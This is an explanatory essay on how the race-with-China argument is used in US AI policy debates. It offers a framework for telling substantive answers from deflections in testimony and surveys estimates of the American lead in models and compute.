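# How the race with China is used to answer, or avoid, questions about AI companies at home

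## Where the race-with-China argument came from and who uses it

American AI companies and officials often present AI policy as a contest that the United States must win against China. This race framing appears in replies to questions about whether a model is safe, whether authors get paid for the books that companies train it on, who will lose a job, and why electricity costs more near a data center. In some replies, the rivalry is relevant to the rule or cost in question. In others, the speaker changes the subject without answering the question, which is a deflection whether or not the speaker intends it.

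A Senate hearing on 10 April 2018 provides a small example of the pattern. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook, was testifying after the research firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of 87 million people from his site. Senator Dan Sullivan of Alaska asked him whether Facebook was too powerful. According to *Senator Sullivan* (2018), a release from the senator's office, Zuckerberg replied that most of Facebook's two billion users lived abroad, that Americans should be proud of this, and that Chinese internet companies were "a real strategic and competitive threat". Zuckerberg did not answer yes or no. Sullivan had mentioned China first, though, when he asked a moment earlier whether anyone could have built Facebook there.

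A reply like that one may answer the question or avoid it. Testimony on safety rules, copyright suits, and fights over state laws and power bills can help settle which it does. So can the sale of American chips to China, where one can compare what speakers do with what they say. Judging the replies doesn't require judging anyone's motives, and the rivalry is real enough that some of the replies may hold up.

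### Who makes the argument, and where

Developers of frontier models (the most capable at a given time), such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, make the race-with-China argument, as do Nvidia and AMD, which design the chips those models run on. Investors who hold stakes in AI companies and spend money on politics, most visibly the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, also make it. So do trade associations and advocacy groups, which write to lawmakers and buy advertisements; one of them, the American Edge Project, gets its money from Meta. Senators and White House officials make the argument too, sometimes in the companies' words.

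These speakers agree that America must stay ahead of China, but some use that premise to argue for more rules and others for fewer. *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (Axios, 2025) reports that at a summit in September 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs AMD, accepted export controls (legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools abroad) for her company's best products but also wanted to get American technology "out into the world". Senator Ted Cruz of Texas put beating China ahead of efforts to regulate.

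Where people make the race argument affects what they have to answer. A witness at a hearing gets a question that someone else chose, so it is easy to compare the reply with the question. A company making a written submission to an agency picks its own subjects. A party filing in court has to respond to an opponent's claims. An interviewer can ask again. Some speakers make the argument without being asked anything. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the AI company Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post the day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, telling the new president that America must win "the AI War".

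### From the 2017 plan to the AI commission

Ten years earlier, that advertisement would have looked odd. In the mid-2010s machine learning was a growing but fairly specialized field, and prominent American technologists were still courting China or dismissing its prospects. Zuckerberg jogged around Tiananmen Square in 2016. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had written that he did not see a very bright future for China, according to Lis Siegel, an Oxford doctoral researcher who discussed the race framing's history on the podcast Computer Says Maybe.

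In 2017, China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) quotes the plan's aim to "firmly seize the strategic initiative" in international competition over AI. The plan called for China to become the world's "primary" leader in AI by 2030, with an industry worth $150 billion. It also listed the lack of high-end chips as one reason China was behind.

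American commentators called the plan a Sputnik moment, after the Soviet satellite of 1957. Siegel thinks they misread it. Chinese has no articles, so the sentence about leadership may mean that China wanted to be *a* primary AI power, not *the* primary one, though she does not claim to settle the translation. She also describes the plan as a "dreamy shopping list" that provinces carried out unevenly while competing for central funds. Her second point seems stronger, because even on the modest translation, Beijing had announced that it meant to compete internationally in AI, and Americans had reason to take notice. By the end of 2017, Schmidt was warning in public more or less that China was already winning, but a list of ambitions from a country that saw itself as the underdog was poor evidence for that.

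Schmidt already sat on a Pentagon advisory board on innovation. By Siegel's account, he suggested that the government set up a commission on AI and national security, Defense Secretary James Mattis wrote a letter in support, and Schmidt became its chairman. In its 2021 final report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned that without action the United States "will likely lose its leadership position in AI to China" within ten years (quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*). The commission asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial AI suppliers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. It closed in October 2021, and that same month Schmidt and another of its leaders opened a privately funded successor with the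 same stated goals, the Special Competitive Studies Project.

According to Siegel, Schmidt, a retired executive, carried so much weight because he held public and private roles at once and used the authority of each in the other. Officials in Washington had little independent expertise in AI to check what he told them, and often little first-hand knowledge of China. Justin Sherman of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, said in The Wire China's *The Bridge Builder* (2022) that Schmidt had "wielded a ton of influence" through the commission, public events and personal relationships with officials. Schmidt explained his turn more simply, telling the magazine to consider what China had already said and done.

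A rival explanation leaves individuals out. He and Heeks describe a school of international relations scholars who think a change in the balance of power inevitably leads to great-power competition, though other scholars dispute this. On the first view, Washington and Beijing would have become rivals over technology whoever ran the commission. Siegel partly agrees. She notes that the trade war had already begun to sour relations, and she does not think one or two people were necessary for the story to exist. The two accounts are compatible. The balance of power can explain why there was a rivalry, but not why AI, of all technologies, became central to it. The advisory boards and the commission seem to be a large part of that explanation.

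Schmidt's position was also more varied than the slogan. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he called for a national strategy to preserve America's lead. In the same passage, he called for rivals to explore limits on AI capabilities and keep collaborating where their interests meet. By November 2024, he was telling a Harvard audience that the United States was falling behind China. The Harvard Crimson (2024) noted this as a shift from his earlier remarks at the same institute.

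### A defense against antitrust and privacy law

While the commission worked on military matters, technology companies were finding a domestic use for the same idea. A press photographer captured the notes Zuckerberg brought to the 2018 hearing. An entry on the possibility of Congress breaking up Facebook included the points that American technology companies were a "key asset for America" and that a "break up strengthens Chinese companies". Zuckerberg did not use the line when Sullivan asked about regulating or breaking up large companies. He said only that not all regulation was bad and that there should be a full conversation about the right kind.

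Zuckerberg brought up China, unprompted this time, when Senator Orrin Hatch asked what changes in the law could prevent another Cambridge Analytica. Quartz's *Zuckerberg's talking points* reproduces the exchange. He said that companies should obtain special consent for sensitive features like face recognition, but that the rules had to leave room for innovation "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Quartz found this an odd point to make at a privacy hearing. It was more specific than his reply to Sullivan, since he named a technology and a kind of rule, and China did have three billion-dollar face recognition companies when the United States had none. But Hatch had asked how to stop outsiders from harvesting users' data, which has little to do with losing ground in face recognition.

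Other companies and lobbies took up the argument. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology firms, collected examples in 2023 and concluded that industry and national security figures were increasingly using the "AI race" to resist antitrust and data privacy regulation, while also asking for public money. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's second-in-command, said in 2019 that people worried about the size of American companies but also realized that Chinese ones "are not going to be broken up". In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce cited the global AI race with China as one reason to oppose a federal privacy bill.

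The fullest version of the argument came in September 2021 from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook. In a white paper, the association raised a security objection to each of several antitrust bills. It said one bill would make it harder for American companies to buy others while leaving foreign rivals free to do so, and another would require American companies to share data and connect their services with outside organizations, including foreign ones. Twelve former defense and intelligence officials later made much the same case in a letter. Politico then found that all twelve had ties to organizations that large technology companies funded or were linked to.

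AI Now regards all this as cynical. The ties are worth knowing about, but they do not refute the white paper, whose points about mergers and data sharing at least describe how a particular law might help a foreign competitor. AI Now's stronger evidence is that China was regulating its own firms. Beijing was pursuing antitrust cases against Alibaba and Tencent and had built up a body of data protection law, though it may enforce that law unevenly. Lobbyists who said that American rules would give Chinese firms an advantage tended to write as if those firms faced no rules at home. The Biden administration also rejected the economic argument. In its July 2021 order on competition, it said the answer to powerful foreign monopolies was more competition at home, not "the tolerance of domestic monopolization".

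### The same argument for opposite policies

*When the Chips are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, is the broadest account of who used the argument and for what. It traces the history of how people in the technology industry used the idea of a race and which policies they linked to it. Liu set out much of the material in the Transformer article on Silicon Valley and Washington.

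The race argument has been used to support a wide mix of policies. As early as 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organization needed billions from the government to keep up. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that matches people at most mental tasks.) One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. Defense suppliers also asked for military money. Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. The Pentagon's request for AI funds rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and his company won a $249 million contract during that period.

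Under President Biden, the argument supported restrictions on China's access to technology. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how the government first targeted individual Chinese firms, then widened its measures to control advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and related technical support. The main expansion came in October 2022. Transformer attributes the policy partly to a belief that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage, and finds that people from a small circle of think tanks and foundations were behind it. Amodei argued for tighter controls on similar grounds.

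In the same years, other companies used the race with China to argue against rules at home. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned that a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, has said that officials in Washington who favor regulating AI change their tone when he brings up China.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) identifies recurring themes in about fifteen hours of testimony from 21 witnesses at six hearings of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 and 2024. Leach calls one theme "AI nationalism": the belief that American AI companies advance the country's values and interests. She thinks it closes off criticism, but her examples are more varied than that. William Dally of Nvidia spoke of balancing national security and abuse against "preserving the U.S. lead", which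 concedes that the lead is not the only concern. Rijul Gupta, head of DeepMedia, used China as a warning against state-driven regulation, not as a competitor. Leach gives representative passages rather than a count, so it is unclear how much of the testimony the theme took up.

A similar limit applies to *When the Chips are Down*. It records technology executives making an argument before officials adopted it, which is suggestive but does not show what those officials would have done unprompted. Liu's article also discloses that Transformer's main funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving, funded some of the think tanks in the story. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the race narrative is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He means the specific story of a race to superintelligence and permanent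 dominance. The claim would go too far if applied to technological rivalry in general, given what Beijing published in 2017.

### 2025: the argument becomes policy

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, then the White House's lead AI adviser, said that the revoked order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". On 23 January, Trump issued a new order that made it US policy to sustain and enhance the country's dominance in AI, and called for an AI Action Plan. The administration invited companies and the public to send proposals for the plan by mid-March.

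*Great Power Antinomies* (Phenomenal World, 2025) notes that the plan came out in late July with "Winning the Race" on its cover. It called for fewer regulatory barriers, faster construction of data centers and more government use of AI, and it discouraged states from regulating. Companies had wanted much of this. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that companies invoked the race to ask for energy infrastructure, access to copyrighted data and an end to state regulation. The usual legal way to end state regulation is preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

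The rivalry was not new in Washington. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* finds more continuity between the two administrations than people often assume, and Biden had said in his farewell address that America, "not China", must lead the world in AI. Democrats and Republicans used similar language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the Republican Ted Cruz telling a Senate hearing in May 2025 that America "has to beat China in the AI race", and the Democrat Maria Cantwell saying there that "we want to win against China".

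The new order did change what companies were replying to when they mentioned China, because the government had asked how to keep America dominant in AI. OpenAI's submission on the Action Plan names China more than 30 times and brings it into every proposal. Liu treats this as a fixation, and it looks like one, but it was also partly an answer to the government's question.

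## How to tell an answer from a deflection

To tell whether a mention of China in OpenAI's submission answered something the government wanted to know, a reader has to compare each reply with the question that prompted it, with some idea beforehand of what would count as an answer. Counting the mentions isn't enough. People who study political interviews have made such comparisons for decades, and much of what they have learned applies to an executive questioned by a Senate committee.

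### Answers, partial answers and deflections

An answer supplies the fact, reason or position that the question asked for, but it doesn't have to come first. *Answers and evasions* (Clayman, 2001) draws on more than 100 British and American news interviews. In one, an interviewer asks a politician what attracts him to a scheme that would make unemployed people work for their benefits. The politician spends three sentences attacking the current system and ruling out smaller cuts before he names an advantage. Clayman treats the whole reply as an answer because the attack led up to that advantage. A reply about China should also be read to the end before it is judged, since a speaker may need a few sentences on Chinese competitors to explain why a rule would do harm.

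A partial answer gives some of the information the questioner asked for. The book *The Psychology of Political Communication* gives an example from 1987. David Dimbleby of the BBC asked the Labour leader Neil Kinnock whether he still held that a Labour government's taxes would hurt nobody earning under £500 a week. Kinnock said that such people would not be worse off in income tax, and Dimbleby pointed out that people pay other taxes too.

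A deflection leaves the question unanswered and changes the subject. Some researchers use the word more narrowly. *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), which describes an automated system for sorting politicians' replies, limits it to replies that start on topic and then make a different point, and uses "dodging" for replies that ignore the question altogether. Here "deflection" covers both, because the distinction matters little for replies about China, where both leave the questioner equally uninformed. An open refusal is different because everyone can see that the question hasn't been answered, as when a witness says that a pending lawsuit prevents her from commenting. *Evasion In Question-Answer Argumentation* (1998) calls this opting out, and contrasts it with evasive "answers" in which the failure to answer is not obvious.

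In 1993 the psychologist Peter Bull and his co-author Mayer classified the ways politicians fail to answer questions. Later versions of their typology list at least 43, such as attacking the question, acknowledging it without answering, and claiming to have answered already. LSE's *The evasive communicative style of Theresa May* applies the typology to the former British prime minister. She made a political point in 92 percent of her equivocal replies, ignored the question in 43 percent and modified it in 26 percent (one reply can fall under several types). Making a political point was also the most common type for Margaret Thatcher, John Major and Neil Kinnock. A reply that turns from the safety of a model to the rivalry with China would usually count as making a political point.

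Bull and Mayer call responses that don't answer the question "non-replies" rather than "evasions", because some questions deserve a challenge. A politician asked "Why do you think your party is going to lose the next election?" can reasonably dispute that the party will lose. An executive asked a question that rests on a false premise about her company can likewise deal with it by saying what is wrong with the premise.

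### Why listeners miss a change of subject

Clayman finds that interviewees who openly change the subject tend to justify it, usually on one of two grounds. The first is fairness, as when a guest insists on responding to an opponent's earlier charge. The second is relevance to a larger matter, as when Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, in a 1996 interview about repealing a gas tax, called the issue "part of a much bigger picture". The rivalry with China suits the second justification well, since almost any other question about AI is smaller. That is a reason to ask how the rivalry bears on the original question, rather than assume it does.

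Other interviewees hide the change of subject, sometimes by repeating a key word with a new meaning. In Clayman's example, an interviewer asked Jill Knight, a British opponent of abortion, how concerned she was about a shorter time limit for legal abortions. She replied that the public was concerned about late abortions. An executive could do the same with "safe" by moving from whether a model is safe to whether America is safe from China.

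*The Artful Dodger* (Rogers and Norton, 2011) reports four experiments on whether listeners notice when a speaker answers a different question from the one asked. In the first, 333 people watched a four-minute clip of a mock political debate. One speaker always gave the same answer about universal health care, but some viewers saw him asked about health care and others saw him asked about illegal drugs. Viewers then tried to identify the question from four options. Of those who saw him asked about health care, 85 percent chose correctly, compared with 45 percent of those who saw him asked about drugs. Another 40 percent of the drugs group thought he had been asked about health care.

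The instructions viewers received strongly affected whether they remembered the question. Among those who saw the mismatched version, 69 percent remembered it when told to watch whether the speakers answered, compared with 39 percent when given no particular instruction. Of those told to consider how much they liked the speakers, 25 percent remembered it, the rate expected from guessing.

The second experiment used audio, with 243 listeners, and added a question about the War on Terror. When the answer matched the question, 82 percent of listeners recalled what had been asked, compared with 54 percent after the drugs question and 70 percent after the terrorism question. The bigger change of subject was easier to notice, and it also lowered listeners' opinion of the speaker. On a six-point scale, they rated him 2.75 after the terrorism question, 3.28 after the drugs question and 3.46 when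 he answered the question he was asked.

In the third experiment, with 275 people, a smooth answer to the wrong question got a better rating (3.24) than a relevant answer full of pauses and "um"s (2.78). In the fourth, with 288 people, keeping the question on the screen while the speaker talked raised recall of the question after a mismatched answer from 39 percent to 88 percent.

These experiments measured memory for a question in a staged debate, so they don't show what a senator would notice. But the same words about health care were an answer to the question one group of viewers heard and a dodge of the question another group heard. We can therefore judge whether a sentence about China is a deflection only by comparing it with the question asked. Not all such replies are easy to spot, because most listeners probably associate China with AI regulation more closely than they associate health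 care with terrorism.

### What a deflection is not

Suppose a senator asks whether a company tested if its model could help someone make biological weapons before releasing it, and the chief executive replies that Chinese laboratories are catching up. The reply may be true, but the senator still doesn't know whether the company ran the test. A speaker can deflect this way without lying, because lying means saying something one believes to be false.

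The chief executive may also sincerely think that falling behind China is the greater danger, and that she has told the senator the most important thing he could learn. Or she may face a question with no comfortable answer. Bull's *Slippery politicians?* (The Psychologist, 2003) follows the work of Janet Bavelas and her colleagues in explaining that people tend to equivocate when every direct reply would have bad consequences, as when a friend asks whether they liked an unsuitable gift. "Is your model safe?" can be such a question, because an unqualified yes may be indefensible and a no would make headlines.

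Outsiders are poor judges of sincerity. Judging the reply alone is fairer to the speaker, and people do it more consistently. For *Did they answer?* (Ferracane, Durrett and colleagues, 2021), several people judged each of 1,000 exchanges from 20 congressional hearings. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.652 on what the witness did (answered, shifted the question or said he couldn't answer), but only 0.376 on the intent behind it. When Zuckerberg, one of the witnesses, told a congresswoman that it "might be useful to clarify what actually happened", one judge saw a correction and another saw him going off on a tangent.

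Lobbying is an attempt to influence law or policy. A lobbyist may answer every question in full, or may not be responding to a question at all. Wang's newspaper advertisement about the AI war, for example, wasn't a reply to a question, so it wasn't a deflection. Readers can still ask whether it showed how any particular policy would affect the contest.

A reply such as "What about Chinese companies, which train on whatever they like?" can be a charge of hypocrisy or a change of subject, but it can also be relevant. If a rule would bind American developers but not Chinese ones, the Chinese companies' conduct helps determine the rule's disadvantages. For the reply to count as an answer, the speaker has to explain this connection and then return to the original question.

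A theory from international relations also fits the race framing. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde describe speakers who present an issue as a threat to the survival of something the audience values, such as the state, and claim that the threat gives them a right to take exceptional measures outside normal politics. They call this a securitizing move, which becomes securitization only if the audience accepts it.

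A securitizing move can answer a question directly. If a general is asked whether Congress should tighten export controls and says yes, because Chinese military AI threatens the country's survival, he has made such a move and answered the question. Zuckerberg's reply to Sullivan left the question unanswered without making a securitizing move, since he asked for nothing exceptional. Securitization theory is therefore more useful for explaining why the race framing can end a discussion than for identifying deflections. Once people believe survival is at stake, weighing a month's delay against a safety test starts to seem frivolous. Asking how much a rule would shorten the lead makes the decision an ordinary trade-off again.

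### The four questions

A reply that invokes the race should be able to withstand four questions:

1. Which lead is at stake? A speaker passes by naming something measurable, such as the capability of the best public models, the supply of advanced chips or the military use of AI. "Leadership in AI" is too vague, because a country can be ahead on one measure and behind on another.
2. How would the rule shrink it? This takes a mechanism, meaning a chain of steps from the rule to the lead. It also takes some reason to think that American developers would slow down more than Chinese ones, since only this relative delay changes the gap. For a cost such as copyright payments, the mechanism runs through money, and the speaker should say what the payment would crowd out. "Regulation kills innovation" fails, because one could say it of any rule.
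3. By how much? An estimate, a range or a comparison will do. So will an admission that the effect is uncertain, if the speaker gives a reason for thinking it large enough to matter. "We will lose" is not an amount.
4. Does the original question get an answer? A listener should be able to write the answer down afterward.

The first three questions check whether a speaker has used the race framing substantively, by showing how the rule or cost affects the contest. The fourth checks whether the speaker has deflected. A reply can pass one part and fail the other. Suppose a senator asks whether a company would accept independent testing. "No, we have to beat China" answers the question but gives the senator no way to judge the reason. A witness who carefully explains the lead, the mechanism and the likely loss, but never says whether her company would accept the tests, offers substantive reasons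 but still deflects. "No, because a three-month test would use up our whole lead in public models, and Chinese developers face no such test" passes all four.

A reply that passes makes claims that others can check, but it can still be incorrect. The three-month figure may be wrong, or the Chinese developers may face a test after all.

A witness with thirty seconds can't be as precise as a company with weeks to write a submission, so it is reasonable to expect less detail on the second and third questions in live testimony, but thirty seconds is enough to answer a yes-or-no question. The test also applies to people who use the rivalry to argue for more rules. When Amodei says that chip sales mortgage the country's future, he should specify a lead, a mechanism and an amount, just as an opponent of safety testing should.

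### A one-off delay and a lasting slowdown

The third question is harder than it looks, because two rules that "slow America down" can affect its lead very differently. Suppose that American developers are three months ahead of Chinese ones, measured by the best publicly available models, and that both sides would improve at the same pace without either rule. This example is invented, and the real lead depends on how it is measured.

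One rule makes developers wait 30 days before each release. The first model under the rule comes out a month late, so the public lead falls from three months to two. The next model is also one month late, not two, because its developer kept working on it during the first wait. The lead stays at about two months while the rule lasts.

Another rule does not change release dates but slows research by 5 percent, perhaps through paperwork that takes up researchers' time. In 12 months, American developers make 0.95 × 12 = 11.4 months of progress, so they lose another 0.6 months each year.

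| Time under the rule | Public lead with a 30-day wait | Public lead with research 5% slower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 months | 2.4 months |
| 20 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| 3 years | 2 months | 1.2 months |
| 5 years | 2 months | none |

For the first 20 months, the wait looks like the worse rule. After that, the slowdown reduces the lead by more than the wait does, and after five years it has eliminated the lead entirely.

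A 30-day wait before public release need not delay internal research. While outside examiners look at a finished model, the company can use it in its own laboratory, including to help build the next one. Its internal lead would still be three months. If the contest that matters is over what the most advanced laboratories can do, the wait might not set the company back.

A company could dispute that. Releases bring in revenue and user feedback, and a developer that had to release one model before starting the next would lose a month each time. If it normally released a model every six months, each cycle would take seven, and three cycles would use up the three-month lead. That would be a substantive argument, and readers could check it against how companies schedule their training.

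The effect on America's lead also depends on how fast Chinese developers progress. If rules in China slowed research there by 3 percent, a 5 percent slowdown in America would shrink the lead by about 0.24 months a year instead of 0.6. If Chinese developers learn partly by studying American releases, a wait before release would slow them too, and the public lead would shrink by less than a month.

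### Hard cases

Some questions are about national security. If a senator asks whether selling a certain chip to China would help its military, the reply can reasonably mention China but still fail to answer the question. Clayman describes an interviewer asking Senator Bob Dole whether he would like to see Paul Volcker reappointed to the Federal Reserve. Dole said he thought Volcker had "been very effective". He stayed on the subject but avoided endorsing the reappointment, and the interviewer asked again. Replying "America has to win the AI race" to the question about the chip would also stay on the subject without answering. A reader can identify such replies with the fourth question, but not by looking for a change of topic.

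When a question has two parts, the fair way to judge the answer is to take each part separately. In 1987 David Frost asked Margaret Thatcher whether she regretted the leaking of a letter and whether it was a black mark against her government. She said she regretted it but didn't say whether it was a black mark. If an executive is asked whether her company tested a model and whether it will publish the results, and she says that it tested the model but then talks about China, she has answered the first question and deflected the second.

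A subtler half-answer narrows the question. In 1995 an interviewer pressed John Deutch, the deputy secretary of defense, on whether chemical weapons had reached American troops in the Gulf War. Deutch denied "widespread" use, then "offensive" use, then "widespread" exposure. Each denial answered a narrower question than the one he was asked. Similarly, a company that is asked about all its models and replies only about its newest one has given a partial answer at best, whether or not it mentions China.

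A reply that an interviewer cuts short is neither an answer nor a deflection. *The Psychology of Political Communication* cites a 1992 interview in which Robin Day asked Kinnock why he had wanted to scrap nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union was a potential enemy, but wanted to keep them now that it was gone. Kinnock had only begun to reply when Day supplied an answer for him: "You made a mistake." The book codes this as an interrupted reply because nobody can know whether Kinnock would have gone on to answer the question.

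Judges may find it hard to be that neutral. In the congressional exchanges that Ferracane and colleagues studied, the dash that marks an interruption in the transcript was one of the strongest cues for the label "shift". Witnesses may look evasive because someone cut them off, or questioners may cut off witnesses who are already evading. Either way, an interrupted reply about China shouldn't count as a deflection until the judge has checked what the speaker said next, or any written answer that followed.

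### Why striking quotations are not enough

Someone who searches transcripts for "China" can pick out the ten worst replies to argue that the race framing is a dodge, or the ten best to argue that it isn't. Quotations chosen this way show that a kind of reply exists and how it works, but not how common it is or whether mentioning China has anything to do with the question going unanswered.

Telling an answer from a deflection is hard partly because public figures leave many questions unanswered on any subject. Bull analyzed 33 televised interviews with British party leaders and found that they gave direct replies to 46 percent of questions. Interviews with three people who weren't politicians, among them Diana, Princess of Wales, averaged 79 percent. If half of all replies mentioning China failed to answer the question, that might only mean that the people who mention China talk like politicians.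 One would have to compare those replies with the same people's replies to similar questions when China didn't come up.

How often someone answers also depends on who is asking. During the 2001 British election, party leaders replied to 73 percent of questions from members of the public and 47 percent of those from professional interviewers. Any direct reply would have done damage for 58 percent of the professionals' questions, compared with 19 percent of the public's. Comparing one company's answers at a hostile Senate hearing with another's on a friendly podcast would therefore mostly reflect the difference in questioners.

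A fair sample would start from a list of occasions fixed in advance, such as every congressional hearing on AI over two years. It would include all the questions on safety, copyright, jobs and local costs, or a random share of them, regardless of the reply. Ferracane and colleagues came close to this by taking roughly equal numbers of hearings from four Congresses and using the first 50 exchanges of each hearing, though they kept to long hearings with a single witness. Submissions and court filings would need separate treatment, because the coder has to treat the agency's request or the opponent's claim as the question.

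At least two coders would then read every exchange independently, with the names of the speaker and company hidden where possible. They would decide whether the speaker answered the question before considering the other three questions, so that a good argument about China didn't make up for a missing answer. They would mark refusals, interruptions and disputed premises separately, and publish how often they disagreed.

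People sorting answers from deflections would disagree mostly about replies that are only partly clear. In *SemEval-2026 Task 6*, Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) trained three people to code exchanges from interviews with American presidents. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.97 when they chose between a clear reply and a clear non-reply. It fell to between 0.65 and 0.71 when one option was an ambivalent reply, which includes partial answers and deflections. AI systems show a similar pattern. The best one scored 0.89 out of 1 at sorting replies into three broad classes, and the best score with nine detailed types was 0.68. Software could therefore do a first pass over thousands of pages of testimony, with people checking the ambivalent replies.

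A sample of manageable size is enough to detect a strong tendency to deflect, though not a slight one. Suppose we compare 200 replies that mention China with 200 comparable ones that don't. If about half of each group left the question unanswered, the margin of error on the difference between the two shares would be about 10 percentage points.

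## Which race is meant, and how large the American lead is

A speaker who says America must stay ahead of China could mean any of at least six contests, and the United States doesn't lead in all of them. The Brookings podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) opens with clips of President Trump saying "we are leading China by a lot", Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying the Chinese are "trailing substantially", and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". In the clips, none of the three says how he measures who is ahead.

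### Six contests

Most people probably think first of the race to build the best model, the one that scores highest on tests of skills such as reasoning and coding. There is a separate race for computing power, or "compute", which depends on how many AI chips a country's companies can run, how good the chips are, and whether there is enough electricity for them. American companies are ahead on models and chips, but China is building power plants much faster. Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with roughly 200 in the United States.

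Adoption is how widely firms, hospitals and government offices use AI. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society, Graylin says he thinks China is doing better at this. He cites more than 100 million daily users for ByteDance's chatbot and 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models. Those numbers show that the products are popular, but not that Chinese firms get more out of AI than American ones.

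Robotics and manufacturing involve a separate race, over which country uses a larger number of intelligent machines in its factories. Graylin's evidence is firmer here, since China accounts for 54 percent of the world's industrial robot installations.

For military use, the newest model an army has approved may matter more than the newest model available. Graylin says the Pentagon can take over 12 months to certify a model for classified work. A lead of a few months in public models could therefore end before officers are allowed to use those models for such work.

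The last contest is to be first to build AI that surpasses humans, either AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person). People who talk about winning once and for all mean this contest.

An argument can fail by switching from one of these contests to another. Suppose a chief executive opposes a 30-day pre-release review of new models. She says that China already installs more than half of the world's industrial robots, and that whichever country builds superintelligence first will dominate the other, so America can't spare 30 days. Both premises might be true without supporting her conclusion. The review wouldn't stop factories from installing robots, and a wait before release need not delay research toward superintelligence. It would directly slow only the race to release the best public model, which she didn't mention.

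Critics of the race framing can also blur which race they mean. Graylin argues that China has chosen the better AI strategy, and cites China's lead in 66 of the 74 critical technologies that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute tracks. Most of those technologies aren't AI, and the institute ranks countries by their influential research papers.

### The newest measures

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. For an open model, it finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high on a general capability index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's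 Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The 93-day figure measures how long ago the leading models were at Kimi's current level, not how long Moonshot will need to match the current leader, Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368. It grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that customers could already use the model through Moonshot's own service on 23 October. If that date is treated as the launch, the lag at launch was 52 days.

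Raschka compares open models with closed ones, not China with America. His figure is still a fair rough guide to the gap between the countries, because the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. But it leaves out closed Chinese models, such as ByteDance's, and unreleased models from either country.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry makes a similar comparison for the research group Epoch AI, using tests of cyber skills. The best open model on those tests in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) give its score as 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had since reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier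 are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the gap at four to seven months for slightly older open models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The newest measure of the American lead in compute compares one Chinese data center with one American one. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China, has the equivalent of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units, estimated from these how much heat the buildings could get rid of and so how much power the servers could draw, and used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee,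 the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times as much compute. Even at the top of the interval, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's compute.

Estimates that compare the countries' total compute, rather than single sites, are also lopsided. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* for November that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. That is roughly seven to one, the same ratio Wang gives. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about a twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia. This larger gap is between two chipmakers' output, and Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips.

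### Why the estimates differ

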